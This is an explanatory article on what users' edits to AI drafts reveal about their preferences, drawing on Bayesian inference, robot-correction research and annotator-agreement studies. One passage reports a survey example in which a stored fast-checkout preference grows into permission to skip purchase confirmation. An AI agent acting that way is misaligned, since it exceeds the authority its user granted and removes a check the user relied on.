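# What a user's edit does and does not show about their preferences

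## What an edit records and what it leaves out

AI writing systems based on large language models (LLMs) draft emails, summaries, clinical notes and computer code. People often edit these drafts before using them, for example by cutting a sentence, swapping a word or correcting a number. Software can store the text before and after, and developers hope to use the difference to adapt the system to its users, so that later drafts need less editing. But the difference shows only what a person changed, and developers also need to know why to work out what later drafts should do differently.

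Developers are interested in edits because users make them in ordinary use, whereas the rankings developers usually train on come from people hired to compare outputs. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users who edit also have a stake in the result, because they need the finished text for their own purposes.

### One round of drafting and editing

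*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes the setting as a series of rounds. Each round begins with a context, x, supplied by the user and their surroundings. It contains the request and may also contain source notes, the text on the screen, the time of day or calendar entries. The system uses x to write a draft, y, which the user revises into y′. If the user changes nothing, y′ equals y. In the next round, the system writes from a new context with the earlier x, y and y′ on file. There is no separate training period, since every ordinary request adds another x, y and y′ to the record.

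Suppose a property manager asks for an email that tells tenants about a new heating system, and attaches some notes. The system drafts this sentence:

> We are thrilled to announce that the new heating system will cut the building's energy costs by 40%.

The manager changes it to:

> The new heating system will cut the building's energy costs by up to 40%.

The two sentences differ by two edits. The manager deleted "We are thrilled to announce that", which meant capitalizing "The", and inserted "up to" before the figure. The manager's reasons for these edits don't appear in either sentence.

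Whether the manager made one edit or two depends on how an edit is defined. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of how clinicians revise AI-drafted medical notes, defines an edit as the smallest textual change that comes from a single intent. By this definition, a manager who made both changes because the whole sentence sounded like an advertisement made one edit, while a manager who disliked the opening and also knew that 40% was a maximum made two. Counting edits this way requires knowing whether the manager had one reason or two, which the texts don't show. In the plainer sense, an edit is one coherent insertion, deletion or substitution, which a reader can identify without guessing why it was made.

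### Edits beside ratings, rankings and instructions

The manager could have responded to the draft in other ways. A rating of two stars out of five would have shown roughly how displeased the manager was, but not which part was at fault. A ranking of two drafts would have applied to all their differences at once. A written instruction, such as "don't oversell things to tenants", gives a reason and some indication of where it applies. It also requires more from the user, who, as Gao and colleagues note, may not be fully aware of their own preferences or may fail to put them into the request. Unlike a rating or ranking, an edit shows exactly which words the manager would not send and which they would send instead, but it does not give the reason, as an instruction can.

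An edit is a form of *implicit feedback*, evidence of what a user wants that comes from ordinary use, without the user stating it. The term is used in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) contrasts explicit feedback, such as ratings and "likes", with clicks, views and purchases, which are implicit and harder to interpret because a click can be an accident and a purchase can be a gift. An edit can be misread in the same way. The manager may have no objection to "thrilled" and may have cut it because a director asked.

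Researchers disagree about whether edits are implicit feedback. Gao and colleagues call them implicit. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, call them "corrective" and reserve "implicit" for what a system infers from behaviour such as clicks or slider movements. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses "implicit" for the follow-up messages in which chat users react to an answer. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report an older definition that they find rather broad, in which explicit feedback is what a person gives consciously and a training method can use directly. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Zou and colleagues emphasize that the user alters the output directly, and Gao and colleagues that the user never states the preference.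 Both are right, since an edit shows the wording the user chose but leaves the reason to be inferred.

The line can also shift with what the user knows. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), people on recommendation platforms now sometimes click or scroll to steer the platform's suggestions. A manager who knows the system learns from edits might likewise make a change partly to teach it, and might correct things they would otherwise let pass.

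The words the manager left alone are even weaker evidence. The manager may have left "will cut" in because they liked it, found it tolerable, or were in a hurry and did not look.

### What the two edits might mean

The deletion could show a wish for brevity, since the opening takes six words and adds no information about the heating. It could show a preference for a plainer tone that leaves out the landlord's feelings, or a dislike of this particular phrase, which many readers will have seen too often. Or the tenants may have received the announcement last week, so announcing the system again would be odd. All four explanations lead to the same revised sentence, so choosing between them requires some prior idea of how common each motive is.

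Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, asked thirty clinicians why they edit notes that an AI system drafts from recorded consultations. Some cut text because the notes were too long for colleagues to read. Some changed wording that was too colloquial for a medical record, and others removed material because it was already elsewhere in the record.

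"Up to" is harder to interpret because it changes the sentence's claim and may correct a fact. If the manager's notes give 40% as the most that the system can save, the draft contradicted them, and the system could in principle have made the correction from x alone. But the manager may have learned about the maximum from the installer by phone, and then nothing in x would have led the system to the right wording. Jeong and colleagues call a change of clinical content "grounded" if the material available to the model supports it and "ungrounded" otherwise, and they add that an ungrounded edit can still be accurate.

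Alternatively, the 40% may have been sound and the manager may prefer cautious claims. Some caution is also strategic, since a landlord may not want tenants to hold it to a promise. Guo and colleagues heard clinicians explain hedges in medical notes both as corrections and as strategy. Clinicians added words such as "likely" because the draft had turned a possibility into a settled diagnosis. One had also learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. Jeong and colleagues also allow that a change in how confident a note sounds can reflect personal style, even though it affects clinical content.

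### Reason and scope

An edit leaves open both its reason and its scope, and a system can get one right and the other wrong. The *reason* is what the user wanted the edit to achieve, such as correcting a fact or softening the tone. The *scope* is which texts that reason applies to, from this message alone to everything the user writes.

The first question is why the manager made each edit. The manager next asks for an email to the same tenants about the laundry room, which reopens on Monday with machines that use 30% less water. Without learning from the earlier edits, the system would write, "We are thrilled to announce that the laundry room will reopen on Monday, with machines that use 30% less water." What it should write depends on how it interprets each of those edits.

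| Reading of the earlier edit | Sentence in the laundry email |
|---|---|
| Deletion: the manager wants brevity | Laundry reopens Monday. New machines use 30% less water. |
| Deletion: the manager wants a plainer tone | The laundry room will reopen on Monday, with machines that use 30% less water. |
| Deletion: the manager dislikes "thrilled to announce" | We are happy to let you know that the laundry room will reopen on Monday, with machines that use 30% less water. |
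| Deletion: the heating news was already out | We are thrilled to announce that the laundry room will reopen on Monday, with machines that use 30% less water. |
| "Up to": 40% was a maximum | … with machines that use 30% less water. |
| "Up to": the manager prefers cautious claims | … with machines that use up to 30% less water. |

The last two rows matter most. If 30% is the measured average saving, "up to 30%" misdescribes it, and a system that took the earlier correction as a preference for cautious wording would add a mistake to a correct email. The opposite error does less harm in this case, because a manager who prefers cautious wording would get the figure without a qualifier and add "up to" again.

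Even if we know that the manager made the edit because they wanted a plainer tone, we don't know how widely that preference applies. It may apply only to the heating email, because the tenants had complained about their bills and cheerfulness would have grated. It might cover all emails to tenants, or all the manager's work correspondence. If it covers everything they write, it also covers a wedding card to a colleague, where "We are thrilled" would be appropriate. Factual corrections also have a scope, but it depends on the subject. "Up to 40%" should appear in any later text about this heating system's savings, whoever writes it, but not in text about washing machines. And if the manager made the edit because the news was already out, we can't infer from it how they would want the next piece of news announced.

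Scope errors occur wherever software stores preferences. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI assistants, gives graders the example of a user who asks once for a snippet in ANSI C, a standardised form of C, and whose stored profile then records a general preference for ANSI C. The profile correctly records what the user wanted but wrongly extends it beyond that request. *PairPref* (2026), another benchmark, tests lasting preferences. Each test item keeps the preference and the request fixed but varies the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case and not in the other. The scope of a preference therefore includes the situations in which it applies as well as how long it lasts.

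Mistakes about a user's preferences matter more when a system acts as well as writes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with long-term memory, treats a stored preference as a standing instruction and discusses which tasks, tools and periods it may govern. In one of its examples, a preference for fast checkout grows over many exchanges into permission to skip purchase confirmation.

An edit may reflect a preference that a group shares or one that only the user holds. Jeong and colleagues separate "global" edits, which reflect what clinicians want as a group, from "personal" ones, which vary from clinician to clinician. This distinction is separate from scope, which concerns which of one user's texts a preference applies to. The manager's dislike of "thrilled" could apply to every email they send even if nobody else shares it.

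### How much changed, and how much it mattered

Researchers usually measure a revision by its *edit distance*, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the revised text. Tokens are the units a program divides text into, often words or pieces of words. Gao and colleagues compute this distance in every round, treat it as a measure of the user's effort, and look for a system that minimizes the total over all rounds.

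If each word is a token, the manager's revision has a distance of 9. Removing "We are thrilled to announce that" takes six deletions, changing "the" to "The" takes one substitution, and adding "up to" takes two insertions. If each character is a token, the distance is 40, for a draft of 100 characters. Removing the opening accounts for most of the distance in both cases.

That ordering may not match anyone's priorities. For tenants who plan to hold the landlord to the 40%, the words "up to" matter more than the six long-winded ones. If the manager had written "at least 40%", the distance would still have been 9, although 40% would then have been the minimum saving instead of the maximum. Distance is also only a rough guide to effort. Deleting the opening takes a second or two, while the decision to write "up to" may have followed a phone call to the installer.

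Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, accordingly use two measures for edited hospital summaries. The first is the edit distance in characters, divided by the length of the longer version so that long and short summaries are comparable. For the second, a language model converts each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers compare the lists. This measure is meant to detect changes in meaning that take only a few keystrokes. But it still gives one figure for the whole text, and *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* argues that such measures do not show what content changed. Even a perfect measure of change in meaning would not show whether "up to" was a correction or a habit.

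### From the edit to the next draft

Developers can use the manager's edits to guide the laundry email in two broad ways. One is to have the system write a *preference description*, a short guess in words at what the manager wants, such as "plain tone, cautious with figures". This description then goes into the model's instructions for the next draft. Gao and colleagues base their framework, PRELUDE, on such descriptions, partly because the user can read and correct them.

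The other way is to change the model itself. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given texts, in this case the revised ones: given the heating request, the model becomes more likely to produce the manager's sentence. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) starts from a *preference pair*, which is two texts for the same context with one marked as better than the other. The manager's version counts as the better text and the draft as the worse one, and training makes the better text more likely relative to the worse. (The word "preference" thus has two uses in this literature, one for a description in words and one for a comparison between texts.)

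A description commits the system to one or a few readings of the edit, and the manager can object to it. With SFT or DPO, nobody has to state why the edit was made or how widely it applies. The model still has to write the laundry email, though, and its developers have to read the result to find out whether it puts "up to" before the 30%.

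## Why one edit fits several reasons

The manager who deleted "We are thrilled to announce that" may have wanted brevity or a plainer tone, may have disliked the phrase, or may have known that the tenants had already heard the news. A system that has to draft the next email needs some idea of how probable each of these reasons is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the calculation:

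> P(reason | edit) ∝ P(edit | reason) × P(reason)

P(reason) is the *prior*, the probability of a reason before the system sees the edit. P(edit | reason) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a user with that reason would make this edit. The system multiplies the two for each reason, then scales the products so that they add up to 1 (∝ means "is proportional to"). This gives P(reason | edit), the probability of each reason given the edit.

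### Reasons that predict the same edit

In an invented example, the prior probabilities are 0.35 for wanting brevity, 0.35 for wanting a plain tone, 0.20 for disliking the phrase and 0.10 for old news. A manager deletes the opening with probability 0.6 if they want brevity or a plain tone, 0.8 if they dislike the phrase, and 0.9 if their tenants have heard the news. Multiplying each prior by the matching deletion probability gives 0.21, 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.67. Dividing each product by 0.67 gives the probability of each reason after the deletion, which is about 31% for brevity, 31% for plain tone, 24% for dislike of the phrase and 13% for old news.

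The system has learned very little from the edit. Brevity and plain tone were equally likely reasons before it, and they still are. The odds between two reasons after an edit equal their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods, and if both reasons make the edit equally likely, that ratio is 1. No algorithm can change this. If a system looks at the deletion and chooses brevity over plain tone, that choice came from its prior rather than the edit. The prior may be a good one, since a large language model has trained on a great many emails and can also use the context.

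Ten such deletions would not break the tie between brevity and plain tone either. Suppose the manager cuts the same opening from ten emails, and each deletion is independent of the others given the reason. The odds of phrase dislike against plain tone then rise from 4:7 to about 10:1, because the small difference between 0.8 and 0.6 compounds. To separate brevity from plain tone, the system needs a text on which they predict different behaviour.

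### When the user changes nothing

The same email may contain such a text. Suppose a long paragraph further down has a plain tone, and the manager leaves it unchanged. Let the probability of this be 0.2 if the manager wants brevity and 0.8 if the manager has any of the other reasons. The probability of brevity then falls from 31% to about 10%, and plain tone becomes the most likely reason at 41%.

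Busy users may often leave long text alone, because shortening a paragraph takes more work than deleting an opening. If managers who want brevity would leave long text alone with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2, the probability that this manager wants brevity stays near 29%.

| Reason | Before any edit | After the deletion | After the untouched paragraph | The same, if busy users often leave long text alone |
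|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 35% | 31% | 10% | 29% |
| Plain tone | 35% | 31% | 41% | 33% |
| Dislike of the phrase | 20% | 24% | 31% | 25% |
| Old news | 10% | 13% | 18% | 14% |

The manager did the same thing in the last two columns. The columns differ because each is based on a different assumption about how users behave, and neither the draft nor the revised text can show which assumption is right.

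Robotics researchers have found that what people leave uncorrected depends on more than what they want. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked sixty people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes, 64 times each, and to guide the arm by hand whenever they saw fit. The robot headed for the right hole in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Participants did not correct about 11% of the coming failures with the worse robot, compared with about 3% with the better one. They also made more needless corrections to the better robot, in about 10% of the trials that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2% for the worse one.

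The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a poor one. If users treat drafts this way, a manager who is used to bad drafts will let more faults pass, and 0.2 will be too low for them.

### The options the user had

So far the likelihoods have been invented. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to calculate them for robots that learn a *reward function*, a formula that scores possible behaviours by how well they suit a person. The paper proposes treating whatever the person does as a choice from a set of options. Often the set is implicit, meaning that nobody lists it. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do.

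The account also needs a way to translate each option into something the reward function can score. For pushes and spoken instructions this takes some work, but for edits it is easy, because each option is already a text. The probability of a choice is then:

> P(choice | reward, options) = exp(β × reward of the choice) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks what suits them best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and the larger β is, the more likely they are to choose the option with the highest reward. Psychologists and economists also use this formula, called the Boltzmann model. Using its result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible reward function. Each possible reason for an edit corresponds to a different reward function, or way of scoring texts.

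What we can infer from an edit depends on which options we assume the person chose from. Jeon and colleagues describe treating a correction either as a choice among all the corrections the person could have made or as a choice between the original and the corrected version. In the second case, we learn only that the person preferred the corrected version.

Leaving "up to" aside, suppose the heating sentence has three possible versions: the draft, the draft without its opening, and the very short "New heating will cut energy costs by 40%." A manager who wants brevity scores them 0, 1 and 2, and one who wants a plain tone scores them 0, 1 and 1, since the last two are equally plain. Set β to 1. If the manager considered only the first two versions, the deletion has a probability of 0.73 under either reason, and the tie remains. If the manager considered all three, the probability is 0.24 for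 brevity and 0.42 for plain tone, because a manager who wanted brevity would probably have cut further. The odds are then about 1.7 to 1 for plain tone, or about 10 to 1 with β at 3. These odds apply only if the manager considered the shortest version, and the manager may never have thought of it.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a system may be wrong about which options a person was implicitly choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when it is. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging and miss a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

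Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot a route across a small grid with patches of lava. The person chose from one list of routes, but the robot assumed a different list. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right list. The median loss was zero in every class of mistake, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. When the best route was on both lists, the average loss was also close to zero, and assuming too long a list helped slightly. The researchers also proved that harmful and helpful mistakes cancel exactly under certain symmetry conditions.

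Results were worse when the person did not have the best route available. The average loss was 0.23 when the robot's list contained all of the person's options and some others, and 2.06 when the two lists only overlapped, with one case reaching 24.7. With overlapping lists, the person's choice could be the worst route on the robot's list. In one example, the person chose between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava.

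Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few, though they drew most of their lists of options at random, which they call unrealistic. A draft gives some protection against a complete reversal, because keeping it is an option that the user knows about and the system can take into account. If the system does count the draft among the options, and the user really prefers the revised text, that text can't be the worst on the list.

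The system can still get part of the reason backwards. Suppose the manager wants a longer, friendlier opening but is on a phone, where they can practically only send the draft or tap a button that shortens it, and they tap the button. A system built on the assumption that the manager could have typed anything will correctly infer that they disliked the opening, but may wrongly infer that they like curt emails. Freedman and colleagues' simulated robot made a similar mistake when it correctly inferred that a person disliked lava but also inferred that they liked long routes.

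### Pushes on a robot arm

Roboticists studied this ambiguity before people commonly edited AI-drafted emails. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup too high above a table, and someone pulls the arm down. The pull will probably tilt the cup as well, so the robot has to infer whether the person meant to correct the height, the tilt or both.

Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot should assume the person means each push to change one thing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, set out the method in full. The robot scores a path by its *features*, which are measurable properties such as the cup's height and angle, and gives each feature a weight. It doesn't know the weights that the person would use, so it has to learn them from pushes. After a push it bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, treats the result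 as the path the person wants, and updates its weights:

> θ(new) = θ(old) + α × [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals along a path, and α sets how far one push moves the weights. If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned one, that feature's weight goes up. This "all-at-once" rule updates the weights for both the height and the accidental tilt.

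The "one-at-a-time" rule is meant to ignore accidental changes. It calculates how probable the observed change would be if the person had meant to adjust the height, then does the same for the angle and any other feature. Under the researchers' simplifications, the most probable feature is the one that changed most. The rule sets every other difference to zero before it updates the weights. It assumes only that the person means to adjust one feature at any given moment, so they can still fix the height first and the angle a second later. In a simulation with a clumsy person, the all-at-once robot needed corrections at 5.2 time steps on average and the one-at-a-time robot at 3.6.

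The researchers then had twelve people try both rules on a real robot arm with seven joints. The researchers chose the correct path and showed it to the participants, so that they could measure how close the robot came to learning it. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both the height and the cup's angle were wrong.

When both the height and the angle were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended with weights significantly closer to the correct ones (p < .0001). It also made fewer updates in the wrong direction on both tasks, and participants thought it less likely to learn something they would have to undo. When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot was better at leaving the angle alone but ended with a larger error in the height (p < .001). Neither rule saved a significant amount of time or force. Losey and colleagues suspect that the one-feature assumption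 helps most when there is more to teach, but this is only a hypothesis because the study had twelve participants, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds.

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence, but Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, argue that a person may need several pushes to convey what they want, and that these may make sense only together. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume only that the corrected path is better than the one the robot had planned, not that it is the person's ideal. They trained models on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the two paths moment by moment identified the person's goal much better than comparing them as wholes, with an error of 0.07 rather than 0.70, where zero is perfect.

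Wang and Fitzgerald also looked at the moments before people stepped in. They assumed the robot's behaviour had been getting steadily worse until then, and a model trained on this assumption better predicted when a person was about to intervene. They did not test whether a robot would behave better if it acted on what these models had learned. Software that stores only the draft and the revised text does not record when the user hesitated or began to object.

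### The one-feature assumption on the heating email

If the system can learn only one feature from the manager's whole revision, it has to ignore either the change of tone or the added "up to", even though the manager may have had a separate reason for each. The robot was in a better position because it made a new guess at every moment of a push, whereas the system gets all of the manager's changes at once.

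Treating the two edits separately avoids this problem, but the system must then compare a change in length with a change in enthusiasm. The deletion shortens the sentence from 18 words to 12 and removes one enthusiastic phrase. If the system counts words and phrases, length changed more, by six to one. If it measures each change as a share of what was in the draft, enthusiasm changed more, because it disappeared completely while length fell by a third. Losey and colleagues put their features on a common scale to compare them fairly, but there is no agreed scale for comparing words with enthusiasm. The developer's choice of scale therefore largely determines which reason the system infers, much as the choice of prior did in the Bayesian calculation.

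The extra change in the text also differs from the tilt of the cup because it can't be avoided. Deleting those six words always shortens the sentence, whereas a steadier hand could have lowered the cup without tilting it, so it makes sense to treat the tilt as an accident.

Inserting "up to" looks like a better case for the one-feature rule, because it mainly changes how cautious the claim is. The system would give more weight to caution, which would be a mistake if the manager was correcting a fact. The manager would still have had only one reason, but the system had no feature for it.

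### When the true reason is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed reasons, even if the true reason isn't listed. Suppose the owner is selling the building, and a lawyer has told the manager not to write "we" in messages to tenants. None of the four reasons covers this, but the calculation still gives them 31%, 31%, 24% and 13%. Nothing looks wrong, because the four reasons explain the deletion quite well.

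Later in the same email, the manager changes "We will contact you" to "The managing agent will contact you." If the probability of this edit is 0.03 for a manager who wants a plain tone and 0.003 for a manager with any of the other three reasons, the probability of plain tone rises from 31% after the deletion to 82% after this edit. The system is now fairly confident of a wrong reason because of an edit that was unlikely under all four.

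In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues described this failure in robots that learn from pushes. They point out that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty considers only which of its hypotheses is correct, not whether any of them is. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed that the robot also estimate how well its hypotheses explain what the person did, and adjust how it uses the correction accordingly. They tested the method on a seven-joint arm, using both pushes and demonstrations of a whole movement.

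In the email example, the total before scaling is 0.67 for the deletion and about 0.01 for the change to "The managing agent". A system that checked this total could decide not to update on the second edit. It could get a similar effect by lowering β in the Boltzmann model. If the manager's choices look random under every reason on the list, a low β fits them best, and an edit then hardly changes the probabilities.

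This check is harder to apply to text than the example suggests, because there are so many ways to reword a sentence that any particular rewording is improbable, even when the true reason is on the list. A total of 0.01 is a warning only if edits whose true reason is on the list usually have much higher totals. Adding "some other reason" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the system would need to estimate how probable each edit is under a reason that nobody has described.

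Robotics researchers have also tried to do without a complete list of possible reasons. In some later work, the robot asks the person to demonstrate the feature it lacks. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey have the robot learn its reward model from scratch, with no assumptions about the task. Such a robot has no fixed list that could omit a reason, but it still has to infer from a few corrections what the person would want in other situations.

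A check on how well the list explains an edit would also miss the case of "up to". A preference for cautious claims explains that insertion well, so a system whose list included this preference but not a phone call from the installer would not detect that a reason was missing.

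## How far readers agree on the reason for an edit

A system may miss the manager's reason because it isn't on the system's list, but the reason may seem obvious to a person who compares the two sentences. Researchers who study revision test whether people see the same reason by showing several readers both versions of a text, asking why the writer made each change, and measuring how often their answers match. Most of this work uses texts that people drafted themselves, such as Wikipedia articles, student essays and scientific papers, so it applies to AI drafts only by analogy.

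### From two versions to a label

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of this research, describes the usual steps. A program splits both versions into units, such as sentences, and pairs each unit with its counterpart in the other version. A unit without a counterpart counts as an addition or a deletion. The program then compares the paired units to find the words that changed. Finally, readers known as annotators choose a reason for each edit from a list.

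The manager's deletion and the added "up to" share one label if annotators label whole sentences, but get separate labels if they label phrases.

Annotators' labels also depend on how much of the text they see. *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024), a study of how scientists revise their papers, gives the example of authors who rename their method. An annotator who sees only one sentence may think the authors switched to a different method, while one who sees both versions of the whole paper will notice the new name throughout and label the edit as a change for clarity.

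### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators label ten edits as either "clarity" or "fact". They both choose "clarity" for seven edits and "fact" for one, and they disagree about the other two. They agree on 80% of the edits, but some of that agreement could be luck, because "clarity" makes up 16 of their 20 labels. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). *Fleiss' kappa* (κ) measures how much of the remaining gap the annotators closed:

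> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the annotators had used the two labels equally often and still disagreed about two edits, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with a correction for small samples. It can handle missing labels. For the ten edits, alpha is 0.41. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

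### Four collections of labelled edits

Yang, Halfaker and colleagues (2017) worked with Wikipedia editors to draw up the list of reasons for edits in *Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia*. Four students with some experience editing the site then labelled whole revisions (everything an editor changed before saving). A revision with several changes could have several labels.

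In *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers labeled individual edits from three kinds of text as fluency, coherence, clarity, style, changed meaning or "other". Ruan and colleagues used the labels grammar, clarity, fact or evidence, claim and "other".

For *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022), Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues asked 86 people, mostly students, to write an essay for or against self-driving cars and revise it twice. Experts labelled the changes with nine purposes, from spelling to new evidence.

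| Texts | What annotators labelled | Reasons on the list | Labels for each | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 4,977 revisions | 13 and "other" | One or more | 0.78 (Cronbach's alpha) |
| Wikipedia, Wikinews and scientific abstracts | 4,018 edits | 5 and "other" | One | 0.36, then 0.50 after relabelling (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Student essays | 3,238 sentence revisions and 2,596 phrase revisions | 9 | One | 0.65 for sentences, 0.78 for phrases (Fleiss' kappa) |
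| Peer-reviewed papers | 11,648 sentence edits | 4 and "other" | One | 0.78 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

The three values of 0.78 do not mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far several people's scores rise and fall together. Alpha increases with the number of annotators if their average correlation stays the same. By the standard formula, four annotators whose labels have an average correlation of only 0.47 reach an alpha of 0.78.

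The agreement score of 0.78 for student essays comes from five pilot essays that all three experts labelled. Each expert then labelled about a third of the collection alone. The experts agreed less about sentences than about phrases, and Kashefi and colleagues suggest this is because a revised sentence often combines several changes with different purposes.

The 0.78 for peer-reviewed papers came after Ruan and colleagues had given their annotators 15 hours of training. During the training, alpha on five practice documents was 0.40. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and common mistakes and labelled the practice documents again. After the first batch of real work, alpha was 0.75. They may have become better at recognizing why scientists revise, or they may have settled on the same convention for doubtful cases. The agreement figures don't show which happened, because the annotators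 checked their answers with each other and against the guidelines, not with the scientists.

The rise from 0.36 to 0.50 in the mixed collection also needs careful interpretation, because Du and colleagues asked expert linguists to relabel only the edits on which three crowd workers had given three different answers. Agreement on those edits could not fall, so even careless relabelling would probably have raised the overall figure.

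### Which reasons readers confuse

In the mixed collection, annotators were least likely to agree on coherence edits, which make the parts of a text fit together better. They disagreed on 312 of the 393 edits that ended up with this label, and most of the dissenting labels were "clarity". They also disagreed on 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits, where dissenters chose "coherence" and "style" about equally often.

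In the peer-reviewed papers, annotators tended to confuse facts with claims. Ruan and colleagues suggest that authors often phrase opinions as facts and put both into one sentence.

Annotators agreed more when the text itself gave strong clues. For Wikipedia edits, Yang and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 for vandalism and 0.80 for copy editing, but only 0.53 for simplification and 0.39 for clarification. *SWiPE* (2023), a collection of edits that simplify Wikipedia pages, shows a similar spread. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, was 0.83 for deleting information and 0.36 for edits to how a text refers to people or things. The more common categories in *SWiPE* generally had higher agreement, so practice may explain part of the difference. An annotator can also see a deletion without knowing why the writer made it.

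The manager's deletion is the kind of edit annotators disagree about most. Du and colleagues define clarity edits as making a text "more formal, concise, readable and understandable", and style edits as expressing the writer's preferences, including emotion and tone. An annotator who thinks the manager wanted brevity would choose "clarity", while one who thinks the manager wanted a plainer tone could choose either label.

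With the list for peer-reviewed papers, which has no label for style, both would probably choose "clarity". They would agree, but the label would not show whether the laundry email should be shorter or merely less excited. Shorter lists often produce this kind of agreement. When Kashefi and colleagues reduced their nine purposes to two, content and surface, kappa for phrases rose from 0.78 to 0.92.

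The added "up to" raises a similar problem. The list for student essays has a "precision" label for words that make a statement more or less specific. Annotators could all give "up to" this label without deciding whether the manager was correcting a fact or being cautious. None of the four lists covers scope, so even a correct label doesn't show whether the reason applies to the next email.

### Twenty-four lists of reasons

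Researchers who move to a new kind of text often write a new list of edit categories. Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2025), in *UNIT*, tried to merge 24 such lists, with 232 categories in total, and found that many categories did not match one to one. For example, "copy editing" on Yang and colleagues' list overlaps with separate categories for rephrasing, grammar and spelling, punctuation, and changes in point of view on four other lists. Categories with similar names can also have different meanings. Yang and colleagues' "clarification" means explaining something already in the text, whereas Du and colleagues' "clarity" includes making the text shorter. A developer who combined edits with these two labels into one category would train a system to treat adding an explanation and cutting words as the same reason.

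Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut then trained three new annotators to use their merged list and two of the original lists. On texts from Du and colleagues' collection, kappa was 0.37 with the original list and 0.40 with the merged one. On another collection of revised scientific papers, it was 0.29 with Ruan and colleagues' list and 0.41 with the merged one. The merged list's clearer definitions and added examples seem to have helped, but agreement was still only at about the border between "fair" and "moderate".

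The 0.29 is also far below the 0.78 that Ruan and colleagues' own annotators reached with the same list. The gap is only approximate because the studies used different measures and texts, but it suggests that agreement depends on the annotators, their training and the texts as well as on the list. A developer who adopts a published list can't assume that their own annotators will agree as closely as the published ones did.

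### One edit with two reasons

The manager may have cut "We are thrilled to announce that" both because it was long and because it was gushing. Most lists of reasons for edits don't allow an edit to have both. Lan, Zhang and Dragut assume in their definition of edit intention that each edit action has exactly one, and they leave edits with several intentions to future work. Their definition allows a paragraph or document to have several intentions, but each edit within it can still have only one. Robots that learn one feature from each push rely on nearly the same simplification.

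The guidelines for the student essays told annotators to give each revision only one purpose, but the annotators sometimes gave two. Kashefi and colleagues discarded these cases for breaking the guidelines, which removed about 54 of nearly 3,300 sentence revisions. Because annotators were following that instruction, the low count doesn't show that writers rarely have two reasons for a revision.

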